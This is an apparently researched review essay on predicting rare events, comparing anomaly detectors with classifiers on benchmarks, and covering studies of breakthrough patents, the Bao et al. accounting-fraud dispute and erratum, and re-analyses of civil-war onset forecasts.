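The assumption holds well for card fraud. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.93 and 0.96 for nine detectors on a standard set of card transactions, including 0.94 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.96 for the local outlier factor. Even with AUCs this high, most alarms can be false because card fraud is so rare.

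Customers who respond to a bank's marketing campaign are harder to find this way, because they need not be unusual in any respect. On such data, *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.73 for an autoencoder, 0.66 for the local outlier factor, 0.62 for an isolation forest and 0.61 for a one-class support vector machine. Deep SVDD, a neural method related to the one-class support vector machine, scored 0.65 on the same customers but 0.94 on attacks that flood a computer network with traffic. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) note in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that fraudsters and network intruders disguise their actions to look normal in isolation, so often only a comparison with close neighbours in the data reveals them.

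In other data, the unusual cases are easy to find but mostly harmless. A widely used record of taxi demand in New York from July 2014 to January 2015 has five labelled anomalies. According to *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), these are the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. A detector that flagged exactly these five would score perfectly on the benchmark, but four of its five alarms would be false for a city official who wanted warning of emergencies. Alerts for money laundering have the same problem.

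### What a few labels add

*ADBench*, the standard benchmark for several years, compared 30 methods on 57 datasets. Han and colleagues trained each method on 70% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and used the default settings throughout. None of the 14 unsupervised detectors was significantly better than all the others.

They then labelled some of the events in the training data and left the rest unlabelled among the ordinary cases. With 1% of events labelled, weakly supervised detectors had a median AUC of 0.76, and most beat the best unsupervised detector. Ordinary classifiers had a median AUC of 0.61, and most needed labels for about 10% of events to beat the best unsupervised detector. But ensemble methods such as XGBoost and CatBoost had a median of 0.76 with 1% labelled.

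In a further experiment, Han and colleagues generated four types of artificial anomalies to test which detectors suited each type. The local outlier factor did best on cases that were odd only in comparison with their neighbours. Distance to the nearest neighbours worked best for cases far from all others and for those that broke the usual relationships between variables. For these three types, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector. Labels helped with the fourth type, anomalies that resembled one another, because a few examples were enough to represent the rest. A user who knows which type of anomaly to expect can therefore do well without labels, but this is hard to know for events that have hardly ever happened.

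Unsupervised detectors also do worse when anomalies are repeated. Copying the anomalies until each appeared up to six times lowered these detectors' AUC by a median of 16%, but hardly changed the results of methods that use labels. A fraud scheme that many people imitate could become harder for unsupervised detectors to catch in the same way.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 36 methods and 61 datasets, including images, text and video as well as tables. The next table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve on tabular data. DevNet is a weakly supervised neural network that learns to give labelled events much higher scores than everything else. XGBOD runs several unsupervised detectors and gives their scores to XGBoost as extra variables.

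| Method | 1% of events labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| XGBOD | 0.481 | 0.688 | 0.816 | 0.864 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

The median unsupervised detector scored 0.365. With 1% of events labelled, XGBoost scored lower than this and CatBoost much higher. With 10% or more labelled, both scored far higher than the median detector, and CatBoost also beat DevNet. Pre-trained models needed even fewer labels. With only five labelled events, LimiX, a model similar to TabPFN, scored 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet, one of the better weakly supervised detectors.

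Mislabeling ordinary cases as events was generally more harmful than mislabeling events as ordinary. This is reassuring for fraud data, where many cases labeled honest may be undiscovered frauds.

### New kinds of event

The usual argument for detectors is that they can flag anything unusual, whereas a classifier learns only the kinds of event it has seen. Yao and colleagues tested this by training methods on some kinds of anomaly and then adding a growing share of other kinds to the test data. When the known kinds were conspicuous and the new ones subtle, weakly supervised detectors such as DevNet performed best at first, but soon fell behind boosted trees and pre-trained classifiers because they had learned the labelled kinds too narrowly.

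Methods that mainly model ordinary cases were stable, as expected from the argument for detectors, but they typically scored no better than unsupervised detectors. CatBoost and the pre-trained classifiers lost some accuracy but remained competitive even when new kinds of anomalies dominated the test. The results best supported the argument for detectors when the new anomalies lay far from the ordinary cases. In that setting, one detector's score rose as the share of new anomalies increased.

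These results suggest that a classifier can detect some kinds of event that were absent from its training data. For example, if past frauds and a new one both involve payments to recently opened accounts, a classifier may catch the new one for that reason. However, the new kinds of event in these tests came from the same datasets as the old ones, with the same variables, and may have resembled them more than a new type of fraud resembles earlier types.

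### Detectors trained in advance

Like TabPFN, some recent detectors are trained on artificial tables before they are applied to the user's data. *From Zero to Hero* introduces OutFormer, a detector trained on about 1.5 million such tables, each with labelled ordinary and unusual cases. The unusual cases had extreme values in some tables and broke the normal relationships between variables in others. OutFormer needs only ordinary cases from the user and has no settings to choose, so the user avoids the difficulty of tuning a detector without labels. TabPFN can also serve as a detector, by predicting each variable from the others and averaging the errors.

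*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets, training them only on ordinary cases. It ranked the detectors on each dataset by area under the precision-recall curve. OutFormer had the best average rank, 4.8, just ahead of an ensemble of classical density models at 4.9 and TabPFN at 5.2. The local outlier factor averaged 6.2, distance to the nearest neighbours 6.7, the one-class support vector machine 8.2 and the isolation forest 9.6. The older methods' results are averages over many settings, which makes them a fair estimate for a user who cannot tune these methods.

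These rankings somewhat overstate OutFormer's performance. The two papers share several authors, and 800 of the 2,446 datasets are artificial and of the same types OutFormer was trained on. On the more than 1,500 real datasets in *From Zero to Hero*, OutFormer had a higher AUC than the nearest-neighbour method in 45% of cases, tied in 14% and had a lower AUC in 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It did significantly outperform every rival on area under the precision-recall curve, so its advantage is probably greatest among the cases ranked most anomalous, which an investigator would check first. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still lists older methods among the competitive baselines, including isolation forests, nearest neighbours, the local outlier factor and one-class support vector machines.

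### What the benchmark datasets contain

Researchers often build anomaly detection benchmarks by taking an ordinary classification dataset and labelling one or more of its classes as anomalies, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes. For example, they might treat pictures of cats as normal and a few pictures of dogs as anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that these anomalies may be too similar to one another to represent real ones. *MacrOData* includes 856 datasets made from relabelled classes, with a target of 5% to 20% anomalies.

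*ADBench* included datasets in which anomalies made up almost 40% of cases. Precision-recall areas of 0.5 or 0.8 on such data are therefore a poor guide to how well a method would predict events that occur once in a thousand cases.

Röchner and colleagues showed that some benchmarks are easy enough for a deliberately crude detector to do well. The detector scores a case by the share of its variables that lie below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On *ADBench*, it ranked second of five methods, slightly ahead of a one-class support vector machine and two neural detectors, although the differences were not statistically significant. It cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of ordinary cases, because neither of the anomaly's coordinates is extreme. Röchner and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare detectors within groups of similar applications,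 instead of averaging results across applications as different as medical scans and card fraud.

*MacrOData* offers an explanation for such results. It infers that most anomalies in *ADBench* look like ordinary cases with random noise added to every variable, and simple distance measures detect such anomalies easily. The paper also criticises near-duplicate datasets, a dataset with only ten anomalies, and datasets so easy that they don't separate good methods from bad, including the card-fraud data.

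For their own benchmark, they searched a collection of 627 million tables for labels such as "fraud", "failure" and "defect". Of the 2,907 candidates that passed automatic checks, 1,300 concerned anomalies, and 790 remained after they removed duplicates. These are probably the best available approximation to real rare events. But each table had to contain anomalies that a random forest trained on labels could separate from ordinary cases with an AUC of at least 0.60. This rule excludes tables on which classifiers fail, which partly explains why the paper found that supervised methods did significantly better than unsupervised ones.

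### Choosing between a detector and a classifier

A classifier cannot be used without labelled events, but a detector is worth trying if events are likely to stand out in the measured variables and somebody can check the flagged cases with little effort. Those checks also produce labels. With one to five known events, a weakly supervised detector or a pre-trained classifier is the better choice. A few dozen events may be enough for boosted trees, depending on how varied the events are.

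When a dataset has hundreds of labelled events of recurring kinds, an anomaly detector has little to offer as a replacement for a classifier. *V4FinBench*, for example, has roughly 1,800 cases of company distress. A detector would flag unusually profitable companies along with failing ones, whereas XGBoost can learn to flag only the failing ones. A logit can do this too, and needs only a sensible sign on the profit variable.

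An anomaly detector's score can be useful as an extra variable in a classifier. Yao and colleagues found that adding such scores to XGBoost raised its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.241 to 0.481 when 1% of events had labels, but by only 0.006 when all events had labels.

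## Studies of company data: breakthrough patents, accounting fraud and new businesses

Hain and Jurowetzki had labels for every breakthrough patent in their data, far more than a classifier needs. They still concluded that regression and other standard classifiers fail on events this rare, and that an autoencoder does reasonably well. That would contradict the benchmark experiments, in which anomaly detectors offered little benefit once hundreds of events were labeled.

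### The patents and the easier task

The 2020 paper describes about 6.5 million US and European patents granted from 1980 to 2016, but its results appear to come from a smaller set used in an earlier version. That version, *Introduction to Predictive Modeling in Entrepreneurship and Innovation Studies* (Hain and Jurowetzki, 2018), used 2,158,295 US patents granted from 2010 to 2015. Both versions report the same results, and in both the autoencoder's test set has 431,659 patents, exactly one fifth of the smaller set.

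The variables include the number of earlier patents and other publications that a patent cites, its technology classes, its inventors and applicants, the size of its family (the patents that protect the same invention in different countries), and indexes of its originality and radicalness. The classifiers also used the patent's technology field.

The easier task was to predict which patents would be in the top half of their year's cited patents, ranked by citations received over the next five years. This group is smaller than half of all patents because many are never cited. The 2020 paper gives the group's share of all patents as 17.5%, 37% and 15% in different places. The counts of correct and incorrect predictions in the 2018 version imply 27%, so these patents are not rare.

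Hain and Jurowetzki set aside a random quarter of the patents for testing. They chose each model's settings by five-fold cross-validation on a tenth of the remaining patents, then fitted the final model on all of them. The table combines the published AUCs with counts from the 2018 version.

| Model | AUC | Patents flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.730 | 48,717 | 32,545 | 67% |
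| Elastic net | 0.730 | 47,999 | 32,131 | 67% |
| Classification tree | 0.607 | 50,422 | 32,120 | 64% |
| Random forest | 0.758 | 71,742 | 45,769 | 64% |

The random forest identified 41% more highly cited patents than the logit, but it also flagged 47% more patents overall. Both models used a threshold of 50%, and the logit would have identified more with a lower one. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The forest's AUC was 0.028 higher, which is a modest lead but far too large to be due to chance, given the 146,706 highly cited patents in the test data.

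The elastic net's penalty made almost no difference, as theory predicts with about 440,000 events in the training data. The single tree flagged patents about as accurately as the logit but ranked them much worse, because it put 84% of all patents in one leaf and gave them the same score.

Part of the forest's lead may come from the random split between training and test data. Inventors often file several closely related patents with similar citations and families, and a flexible model can predict one more accurately if another was in its training data. The effect is probably small, because each group in the best forest had to contain at least 100 patents, which limits how far the model could memorise individual ones.

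### The rare task

The harder task was to predict breakthroughs, the 0.6% of patents that were among the most cited 1% of their year. The logit, the elastic net and the single tree classified no patents as breakthroughs. Hain and Jurowetzki write that the random forest did only "marginally better than a coin toss".

They then trained an autoencoder on 1,715,843 ordinary patents, leaving out every breakthrough. The network took 11 input variables, not including the technology field, and compressed them to nine numbers and then to four before reconstructing the original 11. It had only 223 adjustable weights, which is tiny for a neural network. Its reconstruction error had an AUC of 0.80 on the test patents. Because the test data contained 2,722 breakthroughs, the margin of error is only about 0.01, so breakthroughs clearly differ from other patents on these variables.

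To turn the errors into predictions, Hain and Jurowetzki flagged every patent with an error between 3.8 and 11.

| | Breakthrough | Other patent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,402 | 41,386 | 42,788 |
| Not flagged | 1,320 | 387,551 | 388,871 |
| Total | 2,722 | 428,937 | 431,659 |

The autoencoder caught 52% of the breakthrough patents and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the others. About one in 30 of the patents it flagged was a breakthrough (a precision of 3.3%, which the paper does not report), roughly five times the base rate. Its accuracy was 90%, but never flagging any patent would have been 99.4% accurate.

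A flagged patent was nearly ten times as likely to be a breakthrough as an unflagged one, so the flags might help a company choose which tenth of new patents its engineers should skim. An investor could not sensibly buy 30 flagged patents to get one breakthrough. The published figures don't show how many breakthroughs were among the 500 or 1,000 highest-ranked patents, which the company would probably also want to know.

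### Whether the autoencoder beat regression

Hain and Jurowetzki judged the regressions by how many patents they gave a breakthrough probability above 50%, and the autoencoder by how well it ranked patents. Only 0.6% of patents were breakthroughs, so a logit may rank patents well even if it gives none of them a probability above 50%. Neither version of the paper reports the logit's AUC for breakthroughs.

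There is good reason to expect a useful ranking. The classifiers' training data contained about 10,000 breakthroughs, more than 200 for each variable, so small-sample bias should hardly matter. Suppose the logit ranked breakthroughs only as well as it ranked highly cited patents, with an AUC of 0.73, and its scores followed bell curves of equal width for breakthroughs and other patents. If it wrongly flagged as many patents as the autoencoder did, it would catch about 900 of the 2,722 breakthroughs, fewer than the autoencoder's 1,402 but far more than none. The logit might well do better, because the most cited 1% of patents probably stand out more than the top half.

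The forest's result is also hard to interpret. For the flagging range of 3.8 to 11, Hain and Jurowetzki report a second AUC for the autoencoder, 0.71. This is the average of its sensitivity (51.5%) and the share of other patents it left unflagged (90.4%), which is what AUC equals when a score has only two values. Calculated this way, AUC is 0.5 for a model that flags nothing and slightly higher for one that flags a handful of patents, however well the model ranks patents overall. The forest's AUC, which is close to 0.5, may have been calculated this way. But the AUCs for the easier task came from full rankings, so the forest may instead have ranked the patents poorly.

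The autoencoder's 0.80 is also not comparable with the forest's 0.758, because the two figures are for different outcomes. The 2020 paper describes another possible alternative, a neural network trained on the labels, but gives no results for it.

Much of the autoencoder's error probably just reflects how far a patent is from the average one, which would be a much simpler explanation for its success. Hain and Jurowetzki flagged patents by the ordinary distance between the original and the reconstruction, but they trained the network on a different target. Of the several they tried, the one that gave the best results rewards the network for reproducing the proportions between a patent's variables and ignores their overall size. The network's last layer also cannot produce negative numbers, so it cannot reproduce the standardised value of any variable on which a patent is below average.

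Most of the variables are counts with a long upper tail. The average patent cites 17 earlier ones, and the maximum is 4,756. Unusual patents are therefore mostly those with long citation lists, large families or many inventors. A logit can also pick up this pattern. On the easier task, family size and citations to earlier patents were the two most important variables in both the logit and the random forest. A natural baseline for the autoencoder would be to rank patents by one of these two variables alone, or by distance from the average patent.

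### What the test leaves out

Hain and Jurowetzki chose the flagging range after seeing the errors on the test patents. The upper limit is particularly odd for an anomaly detector, because it treats the most unusual patents as ordinary. They may also have used the same patents to choose the training target, since they call the 20% they held back "validation" data in one place and the test set in another. With 2,722 breakthroughs and such a small network, neither choice is likely to have inflated the results much, and the choice of range does not affect the AUC of 0.80.

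The lack of a split by date matters more. Identifying a breakthrough patent takes five years of citations, so a forecaster at the end of 2015 could learn only from patents granted by the end of 2010. The 2018 data begin in 2010, which makes a realistic test almost impossible. Hain and Jurowetzki warn that a model using technology fields needs retraining as fields rise and fall, but their random split does not measure how quickly such changes would reduce accuracy.

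If the five-year window starts at grant, it had not closed for the latest patents when the first version appeared in 2018. Comparing patents only within the same year reduces this problem, but some of the breakthroughs in the latest years may be patents that attracted citations early.

Family size raises a similar problem. Hain and Jurowetzki describe their variables as known in advance, but companies can add members to a patent family after the original grant. They have most reason to do so when an invention turns out to be valuable. If the count comes from a later copy of the database, it includes information a forecaster would not have had.

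The study therefore shows that a few simple variables help predict which patents will become breakthroughs, but it is weak evidence that anomaly detection finds breakthroughs better than regression does. A convincing test would train all the models on older patents, wait out the five years, and have each model flag the same number of newer patents. It should include boosted trees, which Hain and Jurowetzki list among their models but give no results for.

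### Accounting fraud: the original comparison

Researchers on accounting fraud have also tested their models in time order, but with far fewer events. In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) tried to identify companies whose accounts later led to an enforcement release by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Their dataset has 146,045 company-years from 1991 to 2014, of which 964 (0.7%) are fraudulent. These 964 come from only 413 cases.

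Earlier models mostly used financial ratios chosen by experts. Bao and colleagues instead used 28 raw items from annual reports, such as total assets, inventories and debt. They used only readily available financial data so that the model would be cheap to apply to any listed company, according to their summary, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). Their classifier, RUSBoost, is a form of boosting that trains each tree on a new random sample with as many honest company-years as fraudulent ones.

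The main benchmark was the F-Score, a logit with seven variables that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. For each year from 2003 to 2008, RUSBoost and the F-Score were trained on data ending two years earlier, and each flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. RUSBoost identified 16 fraudulent company-years and the F-Score identified nine. RUSBoost's precision was 4.5%, against 2.6% for the F-Score, and its AUC was 0.725, against 0.672.

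Bao and colleagues also used NDCG, which is a ranking's total score divided by the total for a perfect ranking. A fraud adds more to the total the nearer it is to the top of the list. RUSBoost's NDCG was 75% higher.

Even at face value, a lead of 16 to nine is not decisive, because two equally good models that caught entirely different frauds would show a gap at least this large about 23% of the time by chance. The gap would be stronger evidence if the models caught some of the same frauds, and weaker if several hits were on the same company.

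### The dispute over serial frauds

Many accounting frauds last several years, so a model may score well just by recognising a company from the training data. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues relabelled the training years of such frauds as honest. An analyst at the time would also have seen those years as honest if the fraud was still undiscovered.

Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that this step missed some cases. The program matched training and test years by case number, but 17 of the 413 cases had two different numbers in the dataset because a year in the middle was missing. One of these was the car-parts maker Delphi, whose fraud ran from 2000 to 2004. Its early and later years had different numbers, so the early years stayed labelled as fraud in the training data. Ten of RUSBoost's 16 hits were from these 17 cases.

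When Walker restored the SEC's original case numbers and reran the program, RUSBoost caught nine frauds and its precision fell to 2.5%. The older logit had also caught nine, so the two models were effectively tied, but Walker concluded that the logit was better because its published precision was 2.63%.

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* that they found no evidence that the issue changed their conclusions. They argued that Walker should have chosen a new number of trees after changing the training labels. Walker (2021) pointed out in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that their retuned model caught only one more fraud than his, and that they did not explain whether they had tuned it without using the test years.

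In 2022 the researchers published an erratum in the original journal. The table compares the original and corrected results for the main test period, 2003 to 2008.

| Measure | RUSBoost, original | F-Score, original | RUSBoost, corrected | F-Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught in the top 1% | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| NDCG in the top 1% | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.723 | 0.671 |

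RUSBoost still ranks companies better overall, but it no longer has a clear lead at the top of the list. It catches two more frauds, but the F-Score ranks the frauds it catches high enough to get a better NDCG, which Bao and colleagues had described as more useful to regulators than AUC. Gow (2022) notes in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* that Walker later put the corrected count at eight frauds for each model. A regulator with time to investigate only 1% of companies would have had no clear reason to switch models.

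The erratum puts more weight on the years 2003 to 2005, when RUSBoost still had the better NDCG. Gow objects that the original paper had clearly chosen 2003 to 2008 as its main test period, and that picking the most favourable years afterwards defeats the purpose of an out-of-sample test. Extending the test to 2014 led each model to catch only three more frauds, according to Walker.

The erratum attributes the mistake to an error in the program code, but Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, replies that the code was sound and the undisclosed renumbering was in the data. He asks the journal to investigate possible misconduct. Gow treats retraction as a separate question from misconduct. He argues that the original paper and erratum together mislead readers about the main finding, and that the journal could retract the paper and publish a corrected version. He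 also suspects that such problems are common, and notes that this one came to light only because the journal required researchers to share data and code.

### Later tests against logit

Some of RUSBoost's advantage came from its inputs. An earlier conference version of the paper, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, reports that a logit on raw accounting items beat the traditional logit on ratios. According to *Prediction*, a chapter of an online accounting textbook, the erratum reports an AUC of 0.684 for a logit with all the raw items. On these figures, about a quarter of the gap between the F-Score and RUSBoost comes from the change in inputs and the rest from the change in method.

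*Prediction* also examines when an analyst would have known about each fraud. The original study left a two-year gap between training and test data, on the assumption that frauds take about that long to come to light. But the median time from the end of a fraud to the SEC's release was 3.7 years. An analyst in September 2002 would have been unaware of half of the 1997 frauds that the SEC eventually announced, and of 90% of those from 2000. Many frauds in the recent training years are therefore labelled as honest.

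The textbook repeats the test using only the frauds that the SEC had announced by each forecast date. RUSBoost's average AUC was 0.705, slightly below the corrected 0.723, and its average NDCG in the top 1% was 0.029. Boosting without undersampling had an AUC of 0.666 and an NDCG of 0.011. The difference may not be due to undersampling, because the textbook tried 160 combinations of settings for RUSBoost, with up to 300 trees, and only 18 for ordinary boosting, with up to 50 trees.

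In the same chapter, a lasso logit had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57 in cross-validation on company-years up to 2001, compared with 0.697 for the best version of RUSBoost. At a 50% threshold, it caught none of the 209 known fraudulent company-years and wrongly flagged 13 others. Because logit did so poorly, the textbook left it out of its final test.

That is hard to reconcile with the erratum's AUC of 0.684 for a logit on the same 28 items. The textbook's labels, years and testing method were all different, and it leaves the discrepancy as an exercise for readers. Either way, a logit on raw dollar amounts is a weak benchmark, because a company's inventories mean little except in relation to its sales or assets. Trees can approximate such comparisons with a series of splits, but for a plain logit the researcher has to supply the ratios. The F-Score includes such ratios, but the textbook did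 not test it.

*Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Walker's (2021) doctoral dissertation, uses a stronger logit model, the F-Score. It compares this and other established models with XGBoost trained on a broad collection of financial ratios and other variables. The F-Score performed well in comparison. At the top of the ranking, sorting companies by sales growth alone worked about as well as the more complicated methods.

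XGBoost clearly outperformed logit in *V4FinBench*, where company distress was even rarer. The larger number of events is a likely reason the result differed from the one on the textbook's fraud data. The distress data had roughly 1,800 cases for training, while the fraud data had 209 company-years up to 2001, many of them repeated years of the same fraud. The definition of distress also depended directly on accounting figures, whereas companies committing fraud try to make their figures look normal.

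### Predicting fraud or predicting enforcement

All these tests count a company as fraudulent only if the SEC issued a release about it. The energy company Enron committed one of the best-known accounting frauds in US history, but it has no release of its own in the data, perhaps because it went bankrupt soon after the fraud came to light. *Prediction* found only one related release, about Citigroup's part in helping Enron disguise borrowing. Some "false alarms" may therefore be real frauds that the SEC never pursued, so every model's true precision could be somewhat higher than the published figure.

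The fraud label also depends on how actively the regulator enforces the rules. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because enforcement fell from about 2009, which made it more likely that later frauds had gone undetected. Gow concludes that a model of enforcement releases has little practical use after that. The base rate also depends heavily on how fraud is defined. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* compares nine machine-learning models with logit on Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022, where 6,790 of 48,746 company-years, or 14%, count as fraud. That is about 20 times the American rate, so even a clear winner there would be little evidence of which method predicts rare events better.

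For some users of fraud predictions, the date of exposure matters as much as the fraud itself. *Prediction* gives the example of Matt Earl, an investor who bet in November 2015 that shares in the German payments company Wirecard would fall. He was right about the fraud, but the share price rose from €46.50 to €227.72 by August 2018, and the authorities did not act until June 2020. A regulator might still value a warning that comes five years early. An investor like Earl needs to predict whether a fraud will come to light within a set period, such as the next 12 months, which is a rarer event and requires different labels.

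### New businesses

Predicting which new businesses will grow fast is much like predicting breakthrough patents, because very few of either succeed on a large scale and it takes years to find out which. Hain and Jurowetzki point to the Startup Cartography Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which uses business registration records to estimate the potential of new companies. It covers about 80% of registered US firms over 27 years. One of its aims is "placecasting", or estimating the quality of new businesses in a given place.

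Estimates for a whole place can be useful even when a model can't identify which companies will succeed. Suppose 20,000 companies register in a city and a calibrated model gives each a 0.1% chance of rapid growth. The city can expect about 20 successes, and if the companies' outcomes are independent, the actual number will usually be between 11 and 29. But these probabilities don't help an investor choose ten companies to back, because every company has the same one.

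Hain and Jurowetzki also suggest using predicted quality as a variable in ordinary regressions, for example to study what helps promising companies succeed. Researchers would use machine learning to measure quality and econometrics to estimate effects. This works only if the prediction errors are unrelated to what the regression is studying. If a model systematically underrates companies outside the big technology centres, that error could look like an effect of location in a regression that uses the model's scores.

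## Studies of past civil wars

Researchers who study civil war have far fewer events to learn from than those who study patents or company failures. Their data usually have one row for each country in each year, and the outcome is whether a civil war began there that year. Most of the comparisons below use a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006. Of its 7,140 rows for 1945 to 2000, 116 have an onset, a base rate of 1.6%. The comparisons with machine learning typically use about 90 variables, such as national income, population, type of government and rough terrain, so there are about 1.3 onsets per variable. About 17% of the values are missing.

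### From explaining wars to forecasting them

For decades, political scientists used such data to explain wars. Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, complained that the explanations changed from article to article. They argued that forecasting was a good test even for researchers with no interest in the future, because a cause that changes unpredictably over time has little value as an explanation. To their knowledge, no statistical model of yearly data had correctly given an international conflict a probability above 50%.

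"Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict: A Conjecture" (Beck, King and Zeng, 2000) examines conflicts between pairs of countries, not civil wars. It conjectures that results were so unstable because most causes of war have almost no effect on most pairs but a large effect on the few already close to fighting. If Swaziland became slightly less democratic, its chance of war with St Lucia would barely change, but if Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, they might be much less likely to fight. A model that assumes similar effects for all pairs averages a few large effects with thousands of tiny ones, so its results depend heavily on which pairs the researcher includes.

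In a plain logit, a variable's effect on the probability of war already depends on how dangerous a pair of countries is. If the variable halves the odds of war, the probability falls from 10% to 5.3% for a dangerous pair, but only from 0.010% to 0.005% for a safe one. Beck and colleagues thought that the proportional effect on the odds also varied, depending on many other variables at once, so they used a neural network. In its simplest form, a neural network passes the variables through several logit curves and combines the results in a final one. On new data, theirs predicted about 17% of conflicts, while earlier models had predicted none. The earlier models' failure may be largely due to the 50% threshold, which counted a conflict as predicted only if its estimated probability was above 50%.

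Other political scientists soon disputed the network's advantage. De Marchi and colleagues (2004) found that neural networks did not perform substantially better than logit, according to *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Beck, King and Zeng replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that the network improved on logit's forecasts as much as logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. That could still be a small improvement if the theoretical variables added little.

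Research on civil war also produced explanations that did not forecast well. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large statistical studies had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would start. A variable can easily be statistically significant but nearly useless for forecasting. Suppose that half of the 7,140 country-years have some risk factor, and that 70 of the 116 onsets occur in that half. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but the yearly risk is 2.0% with the factor and 1.3% without it, and ranking countries by the factor gives an AUC of only 0.55.

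Ward and colleagues wanted out-of-sample prediction to become a normal part of evaluating conflict models. They warned that policy advice could otherwise be misleading. In the teaching slides *Prediction and cross validation*, Kindel (2016) sums up this danger as overfitting. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) made a broader case for forecasting, both to inform policy and to advance the science.

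### A random forest against three logits

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, seemed to show that political scientists could forecast much better. They compared a random forest with logits based on three well-known civil war studies, by Fearon and Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler, and Hegre and Sambanis. They fitted the logits in three ways: by ordinary maximum likelihood, with Firth's penalty, and with the lasso. The forest had an AUC of 0.91, while the three studies' logits had AUCs of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.80.

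They also reported a test on new data for Africa and the Middle East from 2001 to 2014. The forest correctly predicted nine of 20 onsets, and the logits predicted none. Other researchers quickly began to cite this result.

Even without errors, the comparison would not have isolated the effect of the method, because the logits used variables that earlier researchers had chosen to explain wars, while the forest could use 90. The count of nine to zero also depended on how Muchlinski and colleagues had balanced the data. According to their code, which Neunhoeffer and Sternberg reprinted in the appendix to a critique, each tree was trained on 30 peaceful country-years and 90 with onsets. For a logit, training on such a sample would multiply the predicted odds by about 180, so a case with a true risk of 0.5% would reach the 50% threshold. The shift may be different for a forest, but it was clearly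 large, because the forest's average predicted risk was 33.6%. The forest was therefore much more likely to predict war than the logits were at the same nominal threshold.

### The re-analyses

Yu Wang (2018) commented on the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues under the same title, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*. Wang noticed that the area under the published curve was visibly larger than the reported 0.91. It was 0.97, because Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn the curve by testing the forest on its own training data. Their plots suggested that the forest missed almost no wars, but under cross-validation it missed a substantial number.

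Wang's correction did not remove the forest's advantage. He confirmed its cross-validated AUC of 0.91 and found that two kinds of boosted trees did better, with 0.94. The difference was much larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, where the boosted trees scored 0.32 and 0.36 and the forest scored 0.14.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) were more critical in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*. They found 42 articles in three leading political science journals that mentioned cross-validation, and the term had four meanings across them. In 17 articles it meant a way to tune a model, and in 11 it meant a way to estimate a model's error on new data. A researcher who confuses these two uses can easily report a tuning score as the error on new data.

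They demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated cases, 5% of them events, and 90 random variables that could not predict anything. A random forest scored close to chance on a held-out test set and under properly conducted cross-validation. When they balanced the whole dataset before splitting it into folds, all the forest's scores were too high, partly because the test folds then contained as many events as non-events. The scores were far too high when they used cross-validation to tune the forest and then scored it on the data it was trained on.

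Neunhoeffer and Sternberg believed that Muchlinski and colleagues had made this last mistake. They retrained the forest on the years up to 1989, which had 88 onsets, and tested it on 1990 to 2000, which had 28. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training data but only 0.07 on the later years. A random ranking would have scored about 0.015, so the forest still did better than chance. Their code fitted only random forests, so the results do not show whether a logit would have done better or worse on the same years.

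They also found no genuine test on the years after 2000. The posted data for those years had only eight predictors, and their names did not match the variables used in training. The posted code randomly drew 737 of the predictions for 1945 to 2000 and compared them with outcomes in 737 country-years after 2000. Because the forest generally gave such high probabilities, some of the randomly drawn predictions were bound to coincide with real onsets.

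The journal's official replicator reached the same conclusion by going through the code line by line. He also found that the file behind the published table of predictions had 737 rows and no country names, while the table listed 19 countries. The journal's editor, Gill (2018), admits in the introduction to the exchange, *Adventures in Replication*, that the journal's staff had rerun the original analysis without noticing the errors. The two outside critiques arrived independently in 2017, and both relied on the journal's requirement that researchers share data and code.

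### The reply

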